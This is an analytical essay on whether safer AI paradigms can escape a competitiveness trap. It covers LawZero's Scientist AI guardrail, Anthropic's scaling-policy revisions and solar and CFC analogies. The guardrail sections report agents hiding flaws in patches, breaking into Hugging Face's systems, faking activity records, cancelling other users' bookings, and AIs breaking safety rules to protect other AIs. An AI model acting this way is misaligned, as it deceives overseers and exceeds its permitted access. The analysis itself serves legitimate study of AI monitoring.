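The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes that C is finite and doesn't show that either number is small. The argument for small values is informal. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger on many related questions, and nothing in the training rewards that pattern. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that wrongly passes 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

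A neural network's errors are rarely independent. A predictor that hasn't learned that a certain kind of flattery is harmful may pass all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If 1% of the predictors in a band have that blind spot, R is at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and that dangerous predictors would be more common if harmful errors barely affected the loss. They also say that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Experimenters could refute a low estimate of R by finding many dangerous predictors in a band, but failing to find them would not confirm the estimate.

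The safety argument also requires that nobody has rigged the data or the starting assumptions, and that the ideal Bayesian predictor would itself be safe behind the guardrail over a whole series of actions. It does not cover honest mistakes from poor data, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build around the predictor.

Much of the engineering remains to be done. The paper specifies what the sorting software must achieve but gives no finished algorithm, and its accuracy results apply in the limit of infinite data and computation. Bengio and colleagues argue that sorting adds information to the text and removes none, so a predictor with the same architecture, data and computation as a language model could in principle predict text equally well. They haven't tested this. They also rule out starting from an existing language model, because the predictor must learn only from sorted records.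 LawZero therefore can't avoid the cost of initial training by adapting an open-weight model, except in experiments.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) nevertheless claims that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That may be right when comparing predictors of this design, because one closer to the Bayesian target should be both more accurate and safer. But an ordinary model trained on the same budget might be more accurate still. Nobody has measured that difference, which would be the alignment tax.

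The formal paper reports no experiments. In November 2026, LawZero's list of research contained theory, and tests on other developers' language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, but no trained Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### Competing with agents

LawZero has not decided what it will eventually sell. In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), its vice-president Catherine Saine says that its immediate aim is a guardrail for existing models, and that later there might be "a totally new model" to rival ChatGPT and Claude.

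Such a model would have to do the work that customers now give to agents. Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is the classic case against it. An agent acts by itself, so it is faster and cheaper than a tool AI, which only gives answers that a person has to read and act on. Branwen also argued that agents become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what data to learn from, which experiments to run and how to use their computation.

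Bengio and colleagues reply that the whole system can act even if the predictor does not. The scaffold can search the web, query databases and run code, then give the results to the predictor. The scaffold's goals are written in code that people can inspect, whereas an ordinary agent's goals are hidden in its trained parameters.

This answers the speed objection better than the intelligence objection. Developers make today's agents capable partly by rewarding them for succeeding at long tasks, and the design rules out training the predictor that way. The scaffold would have to compensate by searching. It might propose 50 actions at each step and use the predictor to estimate each one's chance of success. If the predictor averaged over ten sets of explanations for each action, one step would take 500 estimates, whereas a trained agent might simply act. Better forecasts might prevent enough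 wasted steps to justify the extra computation, but nobody has shown that they would.

The formal paper leaves the design of such agents to later work. LawZero says its research now includes agentic extensions, so it evidently doesn't expect a pure predictor to meet every need.

Some customers may not want an agent. LawZero expects researchers to use Scientist AI to generate hypotheses and estimate probabilities in fields such as medicine and climate science. A drug company that spends years testing each compound might care more about trustworthy probability estimates than about speed. Such sales could support LawZero without affecting the market for agents.

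### Checking other companies' agents

A guardrail has to judge an agent's actions, which can be much easier than doing the agent's job. Lu and Bengio describe a user who asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that it could cancel other people's bookings and removed the person at the front of the queue. A much weaker model could have recognised that this was wrong.

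Other actions are harder to judge. Lu and Bengio also imagine an agent that proposes a software patch and a predictor that estimates the chance that the patch fixes the fault, interrupts an essential service or opens a new security hole. If the agent has hidden a subtle flaw in the patch, the guardrail may need nearly as much security expertise as the agent to detect it. A guardrail with less expertise could block whatever it can't assess, but the larger the gap, the more useful work it would block.

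Even a very capable guardrail needs accurate information. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another. A guardrail that relied on such a record would evaluate the wrong command. Lu and Bengio therefore want to combine the guardrail with ordinary software controls, independent checks and monitoring that the agent can't detect.

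Small risks can also accumulate. Suppose a guardrail approves 1,000 actions that each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01. If the increases add up, the log-odds rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into a 2% risk. Bengio and colleagues suggest a risk budget for the whole series of actions but leave the details to later work.

Lu and Bengio give no figures for the delay or computation that checks would add. They would check only consequential actions. If those make up 5% of an agent's actions, and each check takes four times as much computation as the action, total computation rises by 20%, compared with 400% if every action is checked. The agent also has to wait for each check.

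False alarms could cost more than computation. In a hypothetical example, a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A guardrail that catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks one in every 1,000 harmless actions produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. If a person spends five minutes on each blocked action, the reviews take 84 hours of work a day. When harmful actions are rare, most of the actions that even an accurate guardrail blocks will be harmless.

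The guardrail would compete with the language models that developers already use as monitors. Its advantage would be having no reason to side with the agent. Lu and Bengio mention research on AI systems that break safety rules to protect other AIs, and a monitor with that tendency would be unreliable. Companies have some reason to pay for a more reliable monitor, since Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI. But LawZero still has to persuade companies such as OpenAI and Google to use its guardrail, as BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* points out.

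### How a better predictor could strengthen agents

Using Scientist AI as a guardrail avoids much of the competitiveness trap because it makes the prevailing paradigm safer instead of displacing it. LawZero could succeed without building the best agent. How close to the frontier it must work depends on how far a guardrail can lag behind the agents it checks and still be effective, which nobody has measured.

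However, a guardrail that customers trusted would make agents easier to sell. An AI researcher at KPMG Canada told Patriquin that a widening "trust gap" makes people hold back when using AI. Closing that gap would give agent developers more money for their next models.

The predictor could also improve agents directly, because an agent has to forecast the results of its actions. Code that uses the predictor to find the action least likely to cause harm could as easily use it to find the one most likely to make money. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't rule out using the predictor in an agentic system. In LawZero's own version, the guardrail would screen the agent's actions, but someone who copied the predictor could leave the guardrail out.

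This capability externality is probably small for now. LawZero has published principles and proofs, and a rival would still have to invent most of the working system. The danger will grow if the predictor becomes accurate enough to judge frontier agents, because it will then also be accurate enough to help them plan. LawZero could reduce the danger by keeping the trained model and training details secret, but outsiders would then be less able to scrutinize the system.

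### What public money changes

LawZero began with US$30 million from donors. The total passed US$35 million after a grant from the Gates Foundation in August 2025, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In July 2026 LawZero announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources, but did not say how much.

Much larger sums came from governments. In February, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. In September, LawZero announced that the two countries would provide it with up to C$300 million. The money will help pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).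 This is still small compared with what frontier companies spend, and Bengio says LawZero has a plan to secure billions more.

A company whose models trail the frontier loses customers and then investors. LawZero can work for years on a system that nobody buys, as long as its funders are patient. It can also hold back a discovery that would speed up agents, because it has no shareholders to object. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, "we'll still be opening champagne bottles in this place".

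Non-profit status doesn't change what customers want or how fast rivals advance. A hospital choosing an AI system will still compare Scientist AI with the alternatives, and a guardrail good enough for the agents of 2026 may be too weak for those of 2028.

LawZero says its structure protects it from government and market pressure, but governments have now promised it about six times what donors had given by August 2025. Those governments have their own aims. Canada and Germany want to rely less on foreign technology and help their companies compete globally. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, praised Scientist AI as "homegrown innovation" that strengthens the country's sovereign AI capacity. Funders with such aims might eventually press LawZero to build a capable national agent. They could also create demand for a guardrail by requiring one in public contracts. Whether subsidising a safer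 developer makes a race safer also depends on how its rivals respond.

### Bengio's appeal to frontier staff

In October 2026 Bengio asked researchers at the frontier companies to join the effort, in the open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He granted they have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He wrote that LawZero and similar groups lack time and people.

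Steering usually adds researchers to the frontier, but this appeal would take some away. If the people who make models more capable moved to LawZero, the safer paradigm would advance faster and the prevailing one more slowly. But the appeal is addressed to people who put safety first, many of whom test and monitor the agents already in use. If they left, those agents could be less safe for years before Scientist AI was ready to check them.

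LawZero could also hire only a few of them soon. It had about 40 employees in July 2026 and hoped to have 100 within a year, although the government money may have since raised that target.

LawZero will have more trouble getting time than staff. Bengio rejects the companies' argument that they must race because others will, but he does not expect governments to regulate enough in time. LawZero has yet to demonstrate a working product, while its rivals' agents improve every few months. Unless frontier AI development slows, the guardrail will have to evaluate much more capable agents than the ones that led him to propose it.

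## Anthropic, a safety-minded developer at the frontier

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, deliberately chose to work at the frontier, while LawZero hopes it won't need to. Anthropic promotes safer practice largely within the prevailing paradigm, so its record can't show whether a different architecture could displace language models. But that record does test the logic of the trap, because Anthropic's founders accepted that they would have to compete and bet that a careful competitor would do more good than harm.

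### Why the founders wanted frontier models

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust those leaders with such a powerful technology.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons for studying safety on the largest models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as having models debate each other, work only on large models. Researchers need to see how their methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to convince anyone of the danger.

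Anthropic openly acknowledged that safety research on frontier models might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but that staying far behind would slow the research it considered vital. After training the first Claude in the spring of 2022, it initially used the model for safety research and did not offer it to the public. It also kept most of its capabilities research unpublished to avoid speeding up the field. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

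Anthropic probably lost a great deal through its 2022 decision. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company. The decision may have delayed the commercial race by some months, but didn't prevent it, because a rival could still start it.

### What people understood about the frontier

Some people came away from conversations with Dario Amodei believing that Anthropic would not advance the frontier at all. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, understood this to be a commitment. Gwern Branwen, who wrote the essay on tool AIs, had a similar impression after discussing the matter with Amodei in October 2022. Branwen thought Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but release only its second-best ones and wait for somebody else to raise the standard.

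In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it beat its peers on most of the common benchmarks. In the dispute that followed, employees said the company had never explicitly committed to staying behind its competitors. Some said holding back had been a priority for a time, but never a policy. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, recalled that before joining he had understood the strategy as thinking carefully about each release.

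The 2023 essay is the closest thing to a public promise, but it only explains why Anthropic kept its capabilities research private. Amodei probably described some such plan, since Moskovitz and Branwen had similar recollections of it. Their recollections don't show whether he meant it as a promise.

The plan they described would be an attractive way out of the trap, because a developer that stays one step behind in what it sells gets models worth studying without giving its rivals anything to catch up with. But the developer would lose the highest-paying customers and would need investors willing to fund frontier models it doesn't sell.

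### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments. If a model crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, such as giving real help with biological weapons, the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If it couldn't introduce them in time, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted by PC Gamer.

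Anthropic revised the policy several times. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models of the level below. In May 2025 it decided that its third level of security need not protect against sophisticated insiders, explaining that the dangers at this level came mainly from large numbers of users, not from theft by a few employees. It applied that level to a model for the first time the same month.

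The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the unconditional promise to pause with narrower promises. The table compares the old and new promises for a case in which Anthropic's own safeguards are not good enough.

| Situation | 2023 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay until the safeguards are adequate or the lead is gone |
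| Every close competitor has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Pause | No promise to delay |

The new promises to delay cover only very capable models, roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May, according to its version list.

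The company's stated reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

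In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons for it. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such trials finish, developers have released stronger models. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research institute RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably require government help.

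The last of these is a good reason to rewrite a promise that nobody could keep. The collective action argument goes further, because it would excuse Anthropic from pausing even when it could. Anthropic no longer promises to wait in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the case that worries people most. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects the company to have less than a month's lead when a pause would matter, so the promise that applies when it is ahead may never have much effect.

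The argument against pausing alone is also in tension with Anthropic's wider strategy, which it calls a "race to the top". The strategy relies on rivals copying Anthropic's safeguards, while the argument assumes they would carry on developing if Anthropic paused. Both can be true if rivals copy the less burdensome safeguards and ignore the rest. Anthropic limited its own commitment in the same way. It promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost was no higher than the competitor's, but it did not promise to delay a model for it. On these terms, a race to the top spreads only safeguards whose burden developers will tolerate.

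In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. He also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. If rivals do follow Anthropic's example, they can also follow it in backing away from commitments.

Anthropic has continued to accept some delays. Constantin (2026), in *"I take responsibility"*, reports Amodei saying that the company held back its Mythos model for four months for safety. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until resigning about three months earlier, credits the company with postponing its next large training run, moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and letting outside evaluators work inside the company. These are real sacrifices, but Anthropic can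 reverse such decisions whenever it likes, so they reassure a rival less than a binding promise would.

### Its position in late 2026

By November 2026 Anthropic was at the front of the field. In its announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, it reported that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. It listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. OpenAI released a newer version of Astra that month, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI's best model may be smaller.

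Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's account of the company's securities filing of 2 November. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing. On 19 November it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the largest initial public offering on record. According to Nolan, the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and had more than 5,000 staff.

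The filing also disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if it grows a great deal or keeps raising money, and both would be much harder if its models fell behind. In 2022 it could leave Claude unreleased for months because it had few customers and no public shareholders. A similar delay would now cost it far more because of the contracts that keep it at the frontier.

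### Whether rivals changed

An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". The most visible evidence is the spread of safety policies like its own. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy. OpenAI published its version in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

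Rivals did change after Anthropic did, but Anthropic was not the only influence on them. The evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea, and the British government asked leading developers to publish safety policies before the AI summit it hosted in November 2023. Anthropic's example showed that a company could adopt such a policy and still sell its models, which probably made the request harder to refuse. CA23 argues that Anthropic's overall strategy is deeply flawed but that it probably improved some competitors' practices, which is stronger evidence than the same claim from Anthropic because it comes from a critic.

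The evidence is weaker for particular safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic began using classifiers, separate models that block dangerous requests and answers, to keep Claude from helping with biological and chemical weapons. It says some other companies have since added similar ones. OpenAI first applied its own stricter biological safeguards in July 2025. But OpenAI's policy already required them once a model reached a certain level of ability, and the two companies' models were reaching that level at about the same time. OpenAI might have applied them that month even if Anthropic had never existed.

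Laws offer firmer evidence of change because rivals have to obey them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes company frameworks of this kind as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic says governments have started to require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer would now have trouble dropping its framework altogether. However, a duty to publish a plan is much weaker than a duty to stop when the plan fails, which was the strictest part of Anthropic's original policy.

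Commercial success has given Anthropic a voice in policy, which it doesn't always use to push for stricter rules. Critics accuse it of working to weaken earlier safety bills. A federal bill that the company had drafted leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger than a rival bill in some respects and weaker in others. Mowshowitz also thought it was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law.

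Research access is the benefit that depends most directly on building frontier models. Anthropic has published a good deal of alignment research that other developers can use. In 2023, a safety researcher who wanted to study a large model needed an employer that had built one, but by 2026 anyone could download models only some months behind the best. This weakens the case for building frontier models just to study them, but doesn't remove it, because Anthropic's main worry was about problems that appear first in the most capable systems, where a few months might matter a lot.

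Other developers have adopted Anthropic's training methods more readily than its restraint. Constitutional AI, for example, needs less human feedback and also makes a model less harmful. Nobody has shown that a rival gave up a large commercial advantage because Anthropic had done so first. OpenAI recently published figures on how well its models predict text, which laboratories usually keep secret, and Zarkesh considers this an important step towards a shared way of pacing AI development. But he describes it as a step OpenAI took on its own, without any assurance that competitors would do the same.

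### The charge of racing

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety announced a signed statement against the company. According to *The MisAnthropic Statement*, Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI, which would build its own successors, could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". The statement also accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its interests, and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company".

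The signers disagree widely about AI. They include Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the leaders of several groups that campaign for a pause. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who became known under the name "Beff Jezos" for arguing that AI should advance faster, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. They can agree that Anthropic's reputation for safety is undeserved without agreeing on what the company should do instead. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) likewise focuses on the gap between the company's branding and its conduct.

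Someone can consistently warn about a technology while building it if they believe that others would build it anyway, that they would build it more safely, and that their taking part would not speed up development much. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described its staff in roughly these terms, writing that they understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they expect no rival to act as responsibly (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Bengio, who urges safety-minded staff to leave such companies, takes a different view of how much they achieve by staying.

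Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. This could be true even if Anthropic were the most careful developer. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic has a 50% chance of being the first to build a dangerous system and would lose control of it 10% of the time, while a rival has a 20% chance of being first and would lose control 20% of the time. Anthropic then contributes five percentage points of risk and the rival four, even though the rival would be twice as likely to lose control if it got there first. Whether Anthropic makes the world more dangerous also depends on who would lead if it didn't, and how soon.

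### Whether it sped up the field

Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee, believes the company accelerated the race significantly in three ways: it advanced the frontier, it pressured OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and it helped Chinese developers, who can train their models on the answers of stronger ones (a practice called distillation). He saw Anthropic's research from the inside, so he is a good witness to the first. He gives no measurements of the other two, and he can't easily know what rivals would have done without the pressure.

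He also says the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. The published documents support the early part of this account, and the company almost certainly now leads on some tests, judging by its 2026 results.

Usage data is a poor measure of the pressure Anthropic puts on its rivals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took few users from OpenAI or Google, but their executives may still respond to the fear of losing customers later.

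*Anthropic AI made the right call*, a defence of the Claude 3 release, argues that a strong second competitor could even slow the leader. If OpenAI had a monopoly on the best models, it could charge high prices and investors would give it their money. If several companies were equally strong, investors wouldn't know which would win, so they would divide their money and expect smaller profits from each. This is plausible if total investment stays about the same, but less so after a single share sale that raised $81 billion, since Anthropic evidently attracts new money to the field as well as taking some from its rivals.

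Computing power and staff are hard to increase quickly. OpenAI can't use a chip that Anthropic is renting, so Anthropic's growth may slow its rivals in the short run. In the long run, its orders encourage manufacturers to build more chips. Anthropic says that its founders had led the training of GPT-3 and helped discover the scaling laws, which predict how models improve with size. If they had stayed at OpenAI, the frontier might have moved just as fast under one company's control.

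Defenders can argue that capabilities work is easier to replace than safety work. Other companies would have built strong models to make money, but few had a reason to publish a policy on when to stop. On that view, Anthropic's harm is small and its benefit is larger. The argument is weak on timing, because if Anthropic builds a model two years before a rival would have, the world loses two years of preparation.

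### The missing comparison

Neither the spread of safety frameworks nor the speed of the AI race settles whether Anthropic's strategy worked, because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI powerful enough to transform society arrives in 2030 with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Without Anthropic, it might have arrived in 2031. The risk might then have been 18%, because the remaining developers were more careless, or 12%, because everyone had another year to prepare. Anthropic lowers the risk by three points in the first case and raises it by three in the second, and its public record is consistent with both.

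Evidence from inside rival companies could narrow the range, such as records of why OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their frameworks, or of how they changed their plans after a Claude release. These records would be more useful than another statement for or against Anthropic, but they wouldn't resolve the largest uncertainty, which is how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks very good to people who believe its methods can solve alignment, and that the outlook is grim for every developer if they can't.

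Anthropic's staff have to rely on their own opinion of their rivals, and Zarkesh thinks they have a reason to keep that opinion low. Anthropic justifies advancing the frontier partly by saying that it can't trust anyone else to lead. The better its competitors look, the weaker that justification becomes, and the harder it is for people who joined out of altruism to feel that they are helping. Zarkesh writes that he did not see the full extent of his own bias until he had left. People at OpenAI and Google, in turn, have an incentive to think that Anthropic's caution is mostly marketing.

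## Solar power, CFC substitutes and nuclear reactors

Advocates and sceptics of steering both cite as evidence older technologies whose outcomes are at least partly known. They argue most about solar power. Two other cases are also relevant to the trap: the replacement of CFCs (the gases that damaged the ozone layer) and the early lead one nuclear reactor design gained over its rivals.

### The dispute over solar power

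Gietelink Oldenziel had asked for a case of people deliberately moving to a safer but slightly less competitive technology. He thought solar power was the best candidate, but he doubted that it qualified. He put solar at about 2% of the world's energy and wrote that it had not yet made a noticeable difference. He also suspected that subsidies had achieved little beyond what ordinary technical progress would have brought, and wanted anyone who disagreed to prove it. He thought that building nuclear plants of existing designs, or countering global warming directly through geoengineering, had a far better record than solar. That claim is hard to accept for geoengineering, which nobody has tried at scale.

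One critic answered that solar and wind had already made a huge difference, and that renewables supplied about 40% of the European Union's energy. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that the figure was for European electricity, and that he had meant all energy worldwide.

Solar's share of the world's electricity is still much larger than its share of total energy. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts solar at 8.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, slightly ahead of wind and slightly behind nuclear. According to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), solar panels generated 2,778 terawatt-hours that year, up from 256 in 2015. The 2025 output is about 10 exajoules, or 1.7% of a total energy supply of just over 600 exajoules.

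The lower figure understates solar's contribution. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) explains that the total includes all the energy in coal, oil and gas, about two thirds of which is lost as waste heat, but only the electricity that solar produces. Solar's share rises to roughly 4% if we count the fuel that power stations would have burned to make the same electricity.

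Gietelink Oldenziel's percentage was about right, but solar has had a noticeable effect on electricity generation. In 2025 it met three quarters of the growth in world electricity demand, and generation from fossil fuels fell by 0.2%. Even so, fossil fuels still provide 86% of all energy, and the world used more coal, oil and gas in 2025 than ever before. Solar has mostly supplied new demand and has only begun to displace fossil fuels.

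### How subsidies made panels cheap

In 2010 solar electricity cost an average of $378 per megawatt-hour worldwide before subsidies, according to the World Economic Forum's *The price of solar power has fallen by over 80% since 2010* (2021). Electricity from a new coal plant cost roughly $110. Few buyers would have paid more than three times as much for the same electricity, so governments covered the difference. Germany guaranteed high prices to anyone who generated solar power and paid for this with a levy on electricity bills.

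China supported the manufacturers first. *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China*, published by the University of California research institute IGCC, describes how local governments backed factories that exported panels. When European governments cut their subsidies after the 2009 financial crisis, China's central government created a domestic market to save the industry.

Subsidised demand lowered the price because manufacturers learned from making more panels. The learning rate is the percentage by which the price falls each time cumulative production doubles. If the starting price is P₀ and the learning rate is r, the price after n doublings is

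P = P₀ (1 − r)^n.

Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives an average learning rate for solar panels of about 20%. At that rate, a $100 panel would cost $80 after one doubling of cumulative installed capacity, $64 after two and about $11 after ten.

The actual fall was even steeper. Between 1976 and 2019 the world's cumulative capacity grew from 0.3 megawatts to 578,553, which is almost 21 doublings, and the price fell from $106 to $0.38 per watt. A steady 20% would have brought it down only to about $1. These start and end points imply a learning rate of about 24%. (The page calculates 19.3% from the same data, but its arithmetic contains a slip.)

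The first doublings were also cheap. Doubling the 1976 capacity took 0.3 megawatts of panels, worth about $32 million at that year's price. Doubling the 2019 capacity would have taken about $218 billion of panels, even though panels were much cheaper by then. A government that supports a technology early can therefore buy a lot of learning for little money.

A learning curve alone doesn't prove that production lowers prices, since lower prices also increase production. Our World in Data cites a study of American weapons production in the Second World War, when the war, not prices, determined demand. Costs fell faster as production grew, then more slowly once the war ended.

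### How much of the fall policy caused

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, examined how engineers and manufacturers made panels cheaper.

| Year | Cost per watt (2015 dollars) | Share of sunlight converted | Typical factory's yearly output (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 29.07 | 8% | 1 |
| 2001 | 4.08 | 13% | 13.3 |
| 2012 | 1.08 | 15.2% | 1,000 |

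Better conversion of sunlight accounted for almost a quarter of the fall in solar panel costs. Public and private research was the most important underlying cause over the whole period, but after 2001 larger factories contributed almost as much. Under the model's scaling rule, the growth in factory size from 1980 to 2012 would by itself cut labour, electricity and equipment costs per panel by about three quarters.

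MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power* reports a research team's estimate that policies that enlarged the market account for about 60% of the fall in cost, and government-funded research for about 30%. The team includes private research and larger factories in the 60% because it treats them as results of the growing market. The 60% may be too high if the market would have grown somewhat without those policies.

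*Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) models competition among solar panel manufacturers. It estimates that without subsidies, buyers would have installed 78% fewer panels between 2010 and 2015. The reduction would have been only 51% if manufacturers had innovated as much without the subsidies, so the subsidies also worked by encouraging innovation. But more efficient panels explain only 3 to 32% of the fall in production costs in those years. Cheaper materials and other changes must explain the rest, and policy may not have caused all of them.

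*Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2026) estimates that local subsidies in China explain 40 to 50% of the overall changes in solar innovation, prices and revenues, and that their benefits to Chinese citizens exceeded their cost by 65%, even without counting environmental benefits. Subsidies for innovation gave the best value. An earlier version found that subsidies for production and innovation worked better than subsidies for buyers.

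These estimates cover different years and policies, but none supports the view that subsidies did little. Solar still isn't quite the example that Gietelink Oldenziel requested. It spread widely only as it became cheap, and it is now the cheapest source of electricity in many countries. Governments also had other motives, such as energy security and exports. Solar does support a more expensive version of steering, in which the public pays for a safer technology until it can compete. Reaching that point took about four decades from the panels of 1976, including two decades of heavy subsidy.

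### When temporary support is enough

In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) worked out when a government can stop subsidizing clean technology. In their model, an economy makes goods from a clean input and a dirty one, and scientists choose which to improve. Each improvement builds on earlier ones in the same sector. If buyers can easily substitute one input for the other, research is most profitable in the sector that is already ahead. The dirty sector starts ahead, so it attracts all the research and the gap keeps widening.

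The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε. If ε is 3, a 1% rise in the relative price of the dirty input cuts its relative use by about 3%. When research is equally likely to succeed in both sectors, the profit from clean research as a fraction of the profit from dirty research is roughly

(A_c / A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1)),

where A_c and A_d are the productivity of clean and dirty technology, and α is the share of income that goes to machines, which the paper sets at one third. Suppose the clean technology is half as productive. With ε at 3, clean research earns about 40% as much as dirty research. With ε at 10, it earns less than 2% as much. Close substitutes thus make it very unprofitable to work on the technology that is behind.

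A large enough subsidy moves all the scientists to the clean sector, so clean technology improves while dirty technology stands still. Once the clean sector is far enough ahead, research stays there without a subsidy. At the 2% annual growth in the paper's numerical example, closing a twofold gap takes about 35 years. Each year of delay adds roughly a year to that time, because dirty technology keeps improving.

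Whether a temporary subsidy also prevents an environmental disaster depends on ε. When α is one third, the subsidy can prevent disaster if ε is at least 1.5 and the environment starts in good enough condition. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, research still moves to the clean sector, but the growing economy keeps using more of the dirty input, so the government has to keep intervening. If ε is below 1, the economy needs more of both inputs to grow, and only an end to growth prevents disaster.

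Acemoglu and colleagues expect clean and fossil energy to be close substitutes, at least once people can store and transport clean energy efficiently. They recommend both taxing the dirty input and subsidising clean research. In one of their examples, a government that used only the tax would have to set it 40 times higher at the start than a government that used both.

### Banning CFCs before the substitutes were ready

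Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and cars, propelled sprays, filled insulating foam and cleaned electronics. They were cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects life from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed that rich countries would freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it from 1998. Later amendments required rich countries to stop almost entirely by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join, so staying out offered little advantage.

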